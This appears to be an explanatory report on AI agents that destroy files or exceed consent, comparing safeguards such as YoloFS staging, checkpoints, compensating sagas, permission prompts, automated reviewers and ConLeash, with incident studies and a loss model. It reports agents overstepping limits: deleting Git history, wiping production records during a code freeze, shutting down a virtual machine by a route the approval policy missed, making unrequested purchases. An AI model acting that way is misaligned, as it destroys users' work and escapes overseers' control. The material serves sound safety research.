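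The reports can't show how often agents destroy files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are more likely to post about a lost archive than about a file they restored in a minute, which probably inflates the 40%. Losses that nobody has noticed go unreported, so the share of users who noticed the harm immediately, 83%, is probably too high as well. Users posted 205 of the reports on GitHub, where they complain to the makers of a particular program, and this may raise the count of harness faults. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, more than any other product, but that could reflect how many people use it.

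### How YoloFS handles a destructive command

The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system for agents. (A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and "YOLO mode" is slang for auto-approve.) YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk and holds back every change to a file until the user accepts it.

In one test, the user asks Claude Code to run a project's formatter, which should only tidy the layout of the code. The researchers had rigged the formatter's script to also delete documentation and overwrite source files. On an ordinary file system, the documentation would be gone by the time the command finished.

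Under YoloFS, when the script deletes a document, the file disappears from the agent's view of the disk but the original stays where it was. When the script overwrites a source file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store. The researchers call this staging. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged files and gives the agent a list of what the command created, changed and deleted. In the test, the agent saw that two source files had changed and two documents were missing. It investigated, went back to the snapshot from before the command, read the script and concluded that it was destructive.

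At the end of a session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or rejects them. The agent cannot commit its own changes. YoloFS also keeps the changes that the agent abandoned, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if abandoning them was a mistake.

A permission prompt would have shown the user a routine command before it ran, whereas YoloFS asks for a decision afterwards, when the user can see what the command did. This works for changes but not for reads, because an agent that has read a password can pass it on. YoloFS therefore asks before a command opens files in places such as the home directory, and denies access if nobody answers in time. Work inside the project folder needs no permission by default, so a password file stored there would need its own rule.

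### Eleven traps and 112 routine tasks

The formatter task was one of 11 in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Some commands ran a script the agent could easily read, while others ran through several layers of scripts or a compiled program with no source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same model noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although the researchers had not told it to look for any. With so few tasks, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to over 90%.

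In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, which the agent took to be part of the installation. A tool for fixing configuration files reset two of them, and the agent assumed the new contents were the fix. In each case, the damage had a plausible excuse. The agent accepted the damage done by the deployment script, which was among the easiest to read, but reversed the damage done by two of the three compiled programs.

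YoloFS still held the changes in all three cases, so a user could have rejected them. The researchers didn't test whether a user would, because they scripted the answers to prompts and had no person review the staged changes. A reviewer would have to decide whether the deletion was part of the job, which the agent had got wrong, and programmers checking finished code for silent defects missed most of them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files after a session of work on the Linux kernel, and few people would read a list that long.

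The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without. OpenAI's Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4, because it runs commands in a sandbox and prompts the user only when a command needs to leave the sandbox.

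Almost all the reduction in prompts came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS never asked and Claude Code asked 0.8 times per task. The count leaves out the final review. If a user reviewed each task separately, YoloFS would need about 1.4 responses per task, more than Claude Code alone. YoloFS's advantage therefore depends on longer sessions, in which one review covers many commands but the user has more to check.

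### What checkpoints cover

The checkpoints in current coding products cover less than YoloFS does. Claude Code's checkpoints save only the files it edits, while rolling back to a Replit checkpoint also reverses changes to the app's database.

Saving a copy before each edit works only if the harness can identify which file is about to change. That is easy when the agent uses the harness's own editing tool. It is harder with a shell command, because the harness receives a line of text that may start a script, which may change any file the user can. A checkpoint that relied on the editing tool alone would miss the rigged formatter's deletions.

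Many programmers rely on Git instead, but it protects only the versions they have committed. In two of the reports, an agent's Git command wiped out two or three days of uncommitted work. Git also doesn't protect files the user has told it to ignore, often the ones that hold passwords, or anything outside the project, where 42% of the reported harm occurred. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. One agent did so, deleting at least 76 commits that the user had not yet sent to a server.

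| Means of recovery | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoint | Files as they were before the agent edited them | Remote databases and other outside systems |
| Git | Committed versions of tracked files | Uncommitted work, ignored files, files outside the project |
| Rollback of the whole disk | Every file as it was at that time | Work the user has done since, which the rollback erases |
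| YoloFS | Any local file the agent changed, until the user commits | Outside systems |

YoloFS would not have saved PocketOS's database, because that deletion changed no local file.

A copy the agent makes itself is no substitute for a checkpoint. According to one report, Cowork copied 110 legal documents before deleting the originals. The copies were empty because the files on disk were only placeholders for documents stored in iCloud. A separate program that checked the size of each copy would have detected the empty copies before the deletion.

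### Taking over a task that has already gone wrong

Restoring files is only part of recovery, since someone still has to finish the job. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent has to finish it. They gave six computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with a mouse, a keyboard and in some cases typed commands, long tasks that involved several programs. One such task was finding a figure in a document and using it in an order. The researchers took 619 failed attempts and identified the step where each had gone wrong. They then recreated the desktop as it was up to 25 steps after the mistake and let the same agent continue, with the record of the earlier steps but no warning of the mistake.

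The agents usually missed the error, noticing it in 7.8% to 44.0% of cases, depending on the agent and how many steps had passed. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks when it started from scratch but noticed at most 18.5% of its own inherited errors. In the typical failure, clear evidence of the mistake appeared 17 steps later, and 60% of the errors that became clear did so only at the final step.

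Noticing an error also did little to help agents finish their tasks. GPT 5.5 had the best completion rate, at 25.5%, where a task counted as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest awareness rate five steps after the mistake, at 44.0%, but completed none of those tasks. Averaged across the six agents, individual runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent had noticed the error and 12.2% when it had not. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

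These rates are rough. Only 69 of the 2,250 starting points came from GPT 5.5's failures, so its 25.5% is based on very few cases. The reported figures also conflict unless they use different tests of success, because one agent succeeded in at least 31% of its individual runs, but no agent completed more than 25.5% of its tasks within three attempts. Each agent had also already failed the tasks it was given, so it would have failed some of them again even without an inherited error.

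Hu and colleagues also wrote a version of the handoff that warns the agent of "one or more serious errors" without giving their location or type. They report no results for it, so the benchmark doesn't show how much such a warning helps. The runs in which agents noticed the problem on their own suggest that the warning would not help much, though an agent that trusts it might search harder than one that only vaguely suspects a problem.

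Even a detailed warning may not be enough for a weak model. To create training examples, the researchers gave one of the smaller agents three levels of hints, which identified the faulty step, then the evidence against it, then the affected data. If the agent failed at every level, with up to eight attempts at each, a second model tried once. The paper's cost table lists 3,350 attempts by the second model.

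### What to tell whoever takes over

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested a more specific instruction. They replayed successful runs partway, then pushed each off course by one or five steps. The agent then either carried on or received a picture of the earlier state and an instruction to restore it. A restoration counted only if the screen matched and the remaining steps of the original run then completed the task, because a setting can change without any visible sign.

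Agents with a state to restore succeeded in going back more often, by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The comparison favours them, since the others had no instruction to go back and may have been trying to finish the task another way. Task completion improved much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while two agents that were poor at restoring finished fewer tasks with the extra procedure, one of them falling from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure averages only two runs, so chance could account for several of these changes.

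An agent may not notice that a restoration has failed. In one example, the agent acted as though a font menu was still open when a terminal window was covering it. Whoever restores the state should therefore check the result before the agent continues. A snapshot avoids some of this risk because the software puts the files back, so the agent doesn't have to reverse its own clicks. When Bang and colleagues returned one agent to the exact state before its mistake, it completed more of its failed tasks than when it started over, especially if it had only a few tries.

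The history included with a task also seems to affect how often an agent completes it. A small model finished 44.3% of tasks when its instructions for restoring an earlier state included the history only up to that state, compared with 40.5% when the history also covered the mistake. The comparison covers only one model and three runs, but it's a reason not to paste a whole failed session into the handoff.

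In one example from Hu and colleagues' benchmark, an agent had to order a trophy for each award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. A handoff note with only the message "there is an error in the earlier work" would leave the next agent to search the entire record. A more useful note would identify the mistake (the document lists ten categories, not nine), the last good state (everything before the count was correct) and the effect that still needs repair (an order for nine has already gone through). Nobody has yet compared these two kinds of note directly.

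### When an effect cannot be undone

Restoring the state from before the count would not cancel the trophy order. Someone would still have to cancel it or buy a tenth trophy. Either would be compensation, a new action that makes up for an effect that cannot be undone.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a systematic way to undo changes in databases in *Sagas* (1987). A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. If a transaction runs for hours, it can block others that need the data it has locked. They proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of short transactions that take effect one by one, each paired with another that compensates for it. The system either completes the whole saga or compensates for every step that finished. For example, if steps T1 and T2 succeed but T3 fails, the system runs C2 to compensate for T2,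 then C1 to compensate for T1.

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a workshop. It books a flight for €240 and a hotel for €300, then finds that the workshop is full. If it stopped there, the user would be left with two unwanted bookings. Under a saga, the agent cancels the hotel, which is free until the evening before, and then the flight, for which the airline refunds all but €40.

Compensation doesn't put everything back as it was. Other travellers have been booking in the meantime, so the airline must release one seat rather than reset the seat count to the earlier figure, which would wipe out their bookings. Planning can also reduce what needs compensating. If the agent had tried the workshop first, it would have had nothing to cancel.

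Compensation can fail too, for example if the hotel's website is down. The harness should save each booking reference and cancellation deadline as soon as the booking goes through, because the agent may lose them when a long conversation is summarised. If a cancellation request gets no reply, the agent should check whether the booking still exists before trying again, so it doesn't claim a refund twice. AWS's guidance on agents recommends workflows that combine retries with compensating transactions. It also advises setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure and practising recovery every quarter by causing faults on purpose.

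Some harm remains even when compensation works.

| Effect | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An email gives a wrong deadline | A correction to the same people | Some have already acted on it |
| A password or key leaks | Revoke it and issue a new one | Data that someone copied beforehand |
| The agent takes the last workshop place by mistake | Release it and offer it to those turned away | They have made other plans |

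For effects like these, delaying an action is more useful than trying to repair it afterward. An email program can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, much as YoloFS holds an agent's file changes. A user who spots the wrong deadline in that time can fix the message before it goes out instead of sending a correction.

Choosing a compensating action also takes judgement. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery as steering an agent from a harmful state back to a safe one in line with people's preferences. Those preferences can conflict. If an agent emails 400 customers a price that is too low, the company could honour it, send everyone a correction, or contact only those who have ordered. The agent can work out what each option would cost, but a person at the company should choose, because the company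 will pay for it and answer to the customers.

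## Interface or infrastructure: what decided the outcome in each case

Safeguards can be sorted by whether they would still work if the user fell asleep. A separate backup, a sandbox and a token that can't delete anything would still work, so they are infrastructure. A progress display, a stop button and a list of the agent's assumptions need someone awake to use them, so they belong to the interface. Some safeguards combine the two. YoloFS holds back an agent's file changes automatically, but a person then decides whether to accept them. A permission prompt reliably blocks the action until somebody answers it, but after that the protection depends on whether the answer was right.

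The automated reviewer falls between interface and infrastructure. It works without the user present, but it judges each action instead of applying a fixed rule and, like a person, can misread what the user wanted. Reviewers also differ in what they judge. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues' reviewer looks at a command's effects. Their system first runs each command in a container with no network access and rolls it back if the reviewer blocks it. They say this reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it, and they recommend adding sandboxing and human review for high-stakes actions.

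A reviewer can also do well on one kind of danger and badly on another. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the visibly dangerous commands. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tool calls that went beyond what the user had agreed to, such as deleting a folder in one project after the user had approved work in another. In replays of 50 real sessions from six developers, it stopped 6 of the 291 calls of this kind. The two results are compatible because the reviewer checks whether an action is risky in itself and doesn't track earlier consent. Many of the 291 calls may also have been harmless.

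### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues studied failures on a larger scale, covering 695 incidents. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the databases' "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained. They then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between an agent and the people around it. Their broad definition of an agent includes companion chatbots and voice assistants.

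The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types at three stages. "During interaction" covers failures while the agent is working and a person could still change the result. "When wrong" covers what happens after an error, and "over time" covers slow changes, such as permissions that remain after they are no longer needed. They also recorded whether the person was involved in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy, 453 incidents) or the agent worked on its own between check-ins (high autonomy, 242 incidents).

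| Type of failure after an error | Incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

The counts don't show how often these failures occur, because nobody knows how many agent sessions went well and companies seldom publish the failures they catch themselves. The databases over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. The search also missed cases. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the same databases hold about 230 more. One incident can involve several types of failure, so the last three rows can't be added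 up to 144 incidents.

Some of the coding is also doubtful. The study's accounts of Yue's case and the Australian telecommunications bot go beyond the original evidence, and these are two of only 17 high-autonomy incidents in which a stop or handoff failed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends more on the agent's configuration than on the model. The incidents fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because they differ in many other ways. The researchers propose the right test, which is to vary the configuration while keeping the model and the task the same.

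### Rebuilding incidents without the blamed cause

The later *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test, with 108 offline replications of 96 reported incidents. Each replication has a matched control that is identical except that the reported cause is absent. Agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions when the cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

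In the Replit replication, an agent has to fix a bug in a demo app during a code freeze. The app's tests use the production database, but in the control they use a temporary one. Agents wiped the production records in about half the sessions, but the records survived in all 15 control sessions.

The 15 control sessions were almost certain to be safe, because the researchers required that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm in a control. They are therefore weak evidence about the models, but they do illustrate how a good limit prevents harm however the agent behaves. The more informative result is that current models still fell into the trap about half the time. That result doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Lemkin, because the researchers had to fill in details that the reports left out.

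Wang, Alam and colleagues also tried a remedy aimed at the agent. After each tool call, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. However, whoever writes the warning has to know about the shared database, and a person who knows that can usually give the tests their own database.

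### What might have changed each outcome

The table lists one interface change and one infrastructure change for each case. All the entries, including those in the last column, are judgements about what would have happened, because nobody can rerun the original events. The Replit replication and Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash indirectly test two of the infrastructure changes.

| Case | Interface change | Infrastructure change | Likely to have helped more |
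|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov's photographs | A prompt showing what is in the folder | Deleted files go to a trash folder that the agent can't empty | Infrastructure |
| Dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment | A prompt that explains what the command would destroy | A sandbox without access to valuable files | Infrastructure |
| Silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | A list of requirements that no test covers | A compulsory test of each requirement | Unclear |
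| Aquarium prices | A label marking the youth price as an estimate | None obvious | Interface |
| Tempe crash | An alarm when the driver looks away from the road | Volvo's automatic braking left on | Infrastructure |
| School bus in Austin | A question stating that "No" will send the car past the bus | A rule that keeps the car stopped until the bus leaves | Unclear |
| Yue's inbox | A working stop button on her phone | Access that doesn't allow the agent to delete or archive | Infrastructure |
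| Replit | A notice that testing uses live data | A separate development database | Infrastructure |
| PocketOS | A token page warning that the token can delete storage | The 48-hour delay applied to every deletion | Infrastructure |
| Kiro | A prompt naming the live service it would delete | An agent account that can't delete live environments | Infrastructure |
| Azure virtual machine | A request listing the two checks that didn't run | A block on the shutdown until all five checks pass | Infrastructure |

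Infrastructure looks more useful in eight of the 11 cases, but that count is weak evidence. Most of the cases attracted attention because an agent destroyed something or somebody got hurt. The right limit is also easy to choose in hindsight, whereas someone setting up an email agent would have had to guess which of its powers would cause trouble. Removing the agent's power to delete and archive would have protected Yue's inbox, but it would also have prevented the clean-up she meant to approve.

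In the other three cases, the agent did something it was generally allowed to do. It wrote code, multiplied prices or drove on after an answer. The difficulty was knowing whether the result was correct, and limiting the agent's access can't show that.

### The argument for infrastructure first

People who favour putting infrastructure first can argue from four premises:

1. Agents will sometimes attempt harmful actions.
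2. People who are asked to approve those actions miss most of them.
3. Enforced limits don't depend on anyone's attention.
4. Limits can prevent the worst harm without blocking too much useful work.

If all four are true, a user or company should set limits and backups before relying on prompts.

The first premise requires only a few harmful attempts, and the replications contain plenty. They also suggest that improving defences against hackers won't be enough. Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard.

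The second claim is well supported for shell commands. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People who are concerned about the danger aren't always careful either. In the developer survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. But even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, more than half often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

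But in some settings people do catch most unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to approve or block everyday actions described in plain language. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. The actions were easier to understand than shell commands, and each participant saw only 18 prompts.

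Wang, Alam and colleagues also report that their agents caused no harm when a user had to confirm the action. The replications run offline without human participants, so the user was presumably simulated. That result shows how well confirmation works when the user answers correctly. Anthropic's experiment shows how often real people give the wrong answer.

The third premise holds only for limits that software enforces. Lemkin's code freeze and Yue's request to wait were text in a prompt, and Wang and colleagues call such text "a request the agent weighs against others". Even an enforced limit covers only the routes its designers thought of. Microsoft's agent, for example, shut down the virtual machine by a route the approval policy didn't cover.

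The fourth is the least certain, and most of the objections concern it.

### Who sets the limits

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that agent security is fundamentally about how people and agents interact. Only the user knows what the user wants, so a person has to express it at some point, and an enforced limit is one way to do that. This went wrong with PocketOS's token. Railway enforced the token's permissions exactly, but Crane didn't know how broad they were.

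The paper supports its position with a survey of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users set boundaries (such as which folders the agent can open), 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 let users write rules. None used a model to check each action against the user's original request.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies may choose prompts because they are cheap to build, whether or not they work well. The last finding is also out of date, since the reviewer that became Claude Code's default in August 2026 does judge whether the user authorised an action. The paper also counts folder limits and sandboxes as human-centred because people configure them, although they then work without anyone's attention. It therefore conflicts with the infrastructure-first argument less than its title suggests, since both allow a person to set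 a limit and software to enforce it.

Leaving the limits to a model is still only a partial solution. According to the paper, one system that generates safety rules automatically found about 71% of the rules it needed. Its list could be a useful first draft, but a user who assumed it was complete would be unprotected against the risks covered by the missing rules.

### Limits that people switch off

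A limit can also be so strict that people remove it. Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking, and a user in one of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files switched off delete protection. Both had a reason to do so, but the danger remained.

More often, people probably loosen limits gradually. A user clicks "always allow" to get through one task, and the permission stays in place for the next. The *Reframing* paper found that only two of 21 systems offered any way to narrow permissions again. Temporary exceptions would help. When an administrator lends Microsoft's Azure agent a permission, the permission ends with the task.

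Limits on an agent can lead people to take more risks, even when the limits stay in place. Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission when the agent ran in isolation. That's sensible if the isolation covers everything the agent can damage, but a file sandbox doesn't protect a remote database if the database's password is stored in the sandbox.

### Permitted but unwanted

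In one of the 695 incidents, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through a delivery service for about $31 and charged his card. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report would have given him a list. But that agent would be no use when he did want eggs delivered. A $50 spending cap would have allowed the purchase, and a $20 cap would also have blocked an order he wanted at that price.

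Microsoft's production rule has the same weakness, because it depends on the type of command and not on what the engineer wants. More detailed rules can reduce mistakes but can't eliminate them, because an action that was right one day may be wrong the next for reasons the user hasn't told anyone.

This objection applies mainly to ordinary actions. People don't need an agent that can erase backups or turn off a car's brakes, so they lose little if those actions are always blocked. For an action like buying the eggs, the agent should ask the user, and a wrong answer costs $31.

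### Experiments with better permission choices

If people have to set the limits, how software asks them to do so matters. Yan compared three ways of asking in a study of 113 people in the United States, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and errands. No real money or accounts were involved. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

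The first group approved every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
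| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the automated review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

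Most participants had postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. The groups saw different prompts, because people who chose "never" weren't asked. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all unrequested actions in the rules group went ahead, counting those that people had blocked or allowed in advance. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

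Stricter rules would have helped most with private information, where both of the agent's actions were unrequested. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 54% of unrequested actions, about the same as with automated review. But participants didn't know what the agent would do later, and a ban might have blocked an action they needed.

In the automated-review group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Blocking the referred actions instead would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three things the user had asked for. The model made each decision only once, so catching all seven could partly be luck.

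*Options, Not Clicks* tests a narrower form of "always allow". If an agent asks to email a brochure and the user clicks an ordinary "always allow" button, the agent can then email anything to anyone. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers choices such as emailing files from one folder to one recipient. If the agent later tries to send a different file to somebody else, ConLeash prompts the user again.

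Sixteen people took part in the ConLeash experiment, 13 of whom had said beforehand that they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Participants chose an "always allow" option in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, but each lasting permission they gave in ConLeash allowed less. ConLeash then let 41.9% of tool calls through without a prompt because they fell within limits the user had already set.

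On the 50 replayed developer sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond earlier consent (95.5%), while an ordinary "always allow" detected none. The comparison favours ConLeash because its designers labelled the calls using the same idea of a boundary that the system enforces. Detection also often means another prompt, which the user may approve without reading. ConLeash averaged between five and six of these detections per session, not counting false alarms.

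Participants could also write absolute bans in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of 48 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret. Davidov might well have written the same rule about his photos. A system that can't interpret a ban should alert the user at once and ask which folder they mean.

The two experiments suggest that people find it easier to set a limit when they can see a concrete action than when they have to decide about all future spending or deletion. But the experiments used different people and tasks, and neither compared the two approaches directly. Both were also too short to show whether the limits would still suit the user a month later.

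### Catching harm or undoing it

A simple model helps to compare the value of catching harmful actions with the value of being able to undo them:

expected loss = N(1 − c)[(1 − u)D + uR]

N is the number of harmful actions the agent attempts, c is the share that a person or a system catches beforehand, and u is the share of the rest that people can undo. Each permanent loss costs D, and each repair costs R.

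Suppose N is 10, D is 100 and R is 5, all invented numbers. The starting value of c, 0.136, comes from Anthropic's testers. The starting value of u, 0.6, matches the share of cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where recovery was possible, but those reports probably overstate permanent losses, so 0.6 is little better than a guess. The improved values, 0.5 and 0.95, are also invented.

| Situation | c | u | Expected loss |
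|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.136 | 0.6 | 372 |
| People catch half the harmful actions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 215 |
| People can undo 95% of what gets through | 0.136 | 0.95 | 84 |
| Both improvements | 0.5 | 0.95 | 49 |
| An automated reviewer catches 89% | 0.89 | 0.6 | 47 |

At the starting point, about 8.6 harmful actions get through, and each causes an average loss of 43. Better backups reduce that average to under 10. To cut the total loss as much by catching more harmful actions, people would have to stop about 80% of them, nearly six times the testers' rate.

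The automated reviewer does better still, without any change to backups. With these numbers, good recovery or a much better judge helps more than a modest improvement in human attention, so the model doesn't show that infrastructure always beats judgement. The 89% figure applies to visibly dangerous commands and would be too high for many other mistakes.

The ranking holds only if a repaired error does much less damage than a permanent loss. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers still spent a weekend without their bookings. If R, the loss from each repaired error, were 50 instead of 5, catching half the actions would reduce the total loss to 350, while making 95% undoable would reduce it only to 454. With the other numbers unchanged, the ranking reverses once R exceeds about 30% of a permanent loss. A fast restore is therefore much more valuable than one that takes two days.

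The model also assumes that safeguards don't change how people use the agent, but someone with excellent backups may give it riskier work. With u at 0.95, though, N would have to rise from 10 to about 44 before the expected loss returned to 372. The model also leaves out the loss from blocking useful actions, which would make a strict reviewer or an overly narrow limit look worse.

When nothing can be undone, the ranking reverses. No backup can undo the harm when an agent publishes a customer's medical records or hits a pedestrian. With u fixed at zero, the expected loss starts at 864, and spending on backups doesn't reduce it. If people catch half the actions, the loss falls to 500, and a reviewer that catches 89% would reduce it to 110. Infrastructure can still help by stopping the attempt before it reaches its target. An agent with no access to the medical records can't publish them, even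 if someone answers its prompts carelessly.
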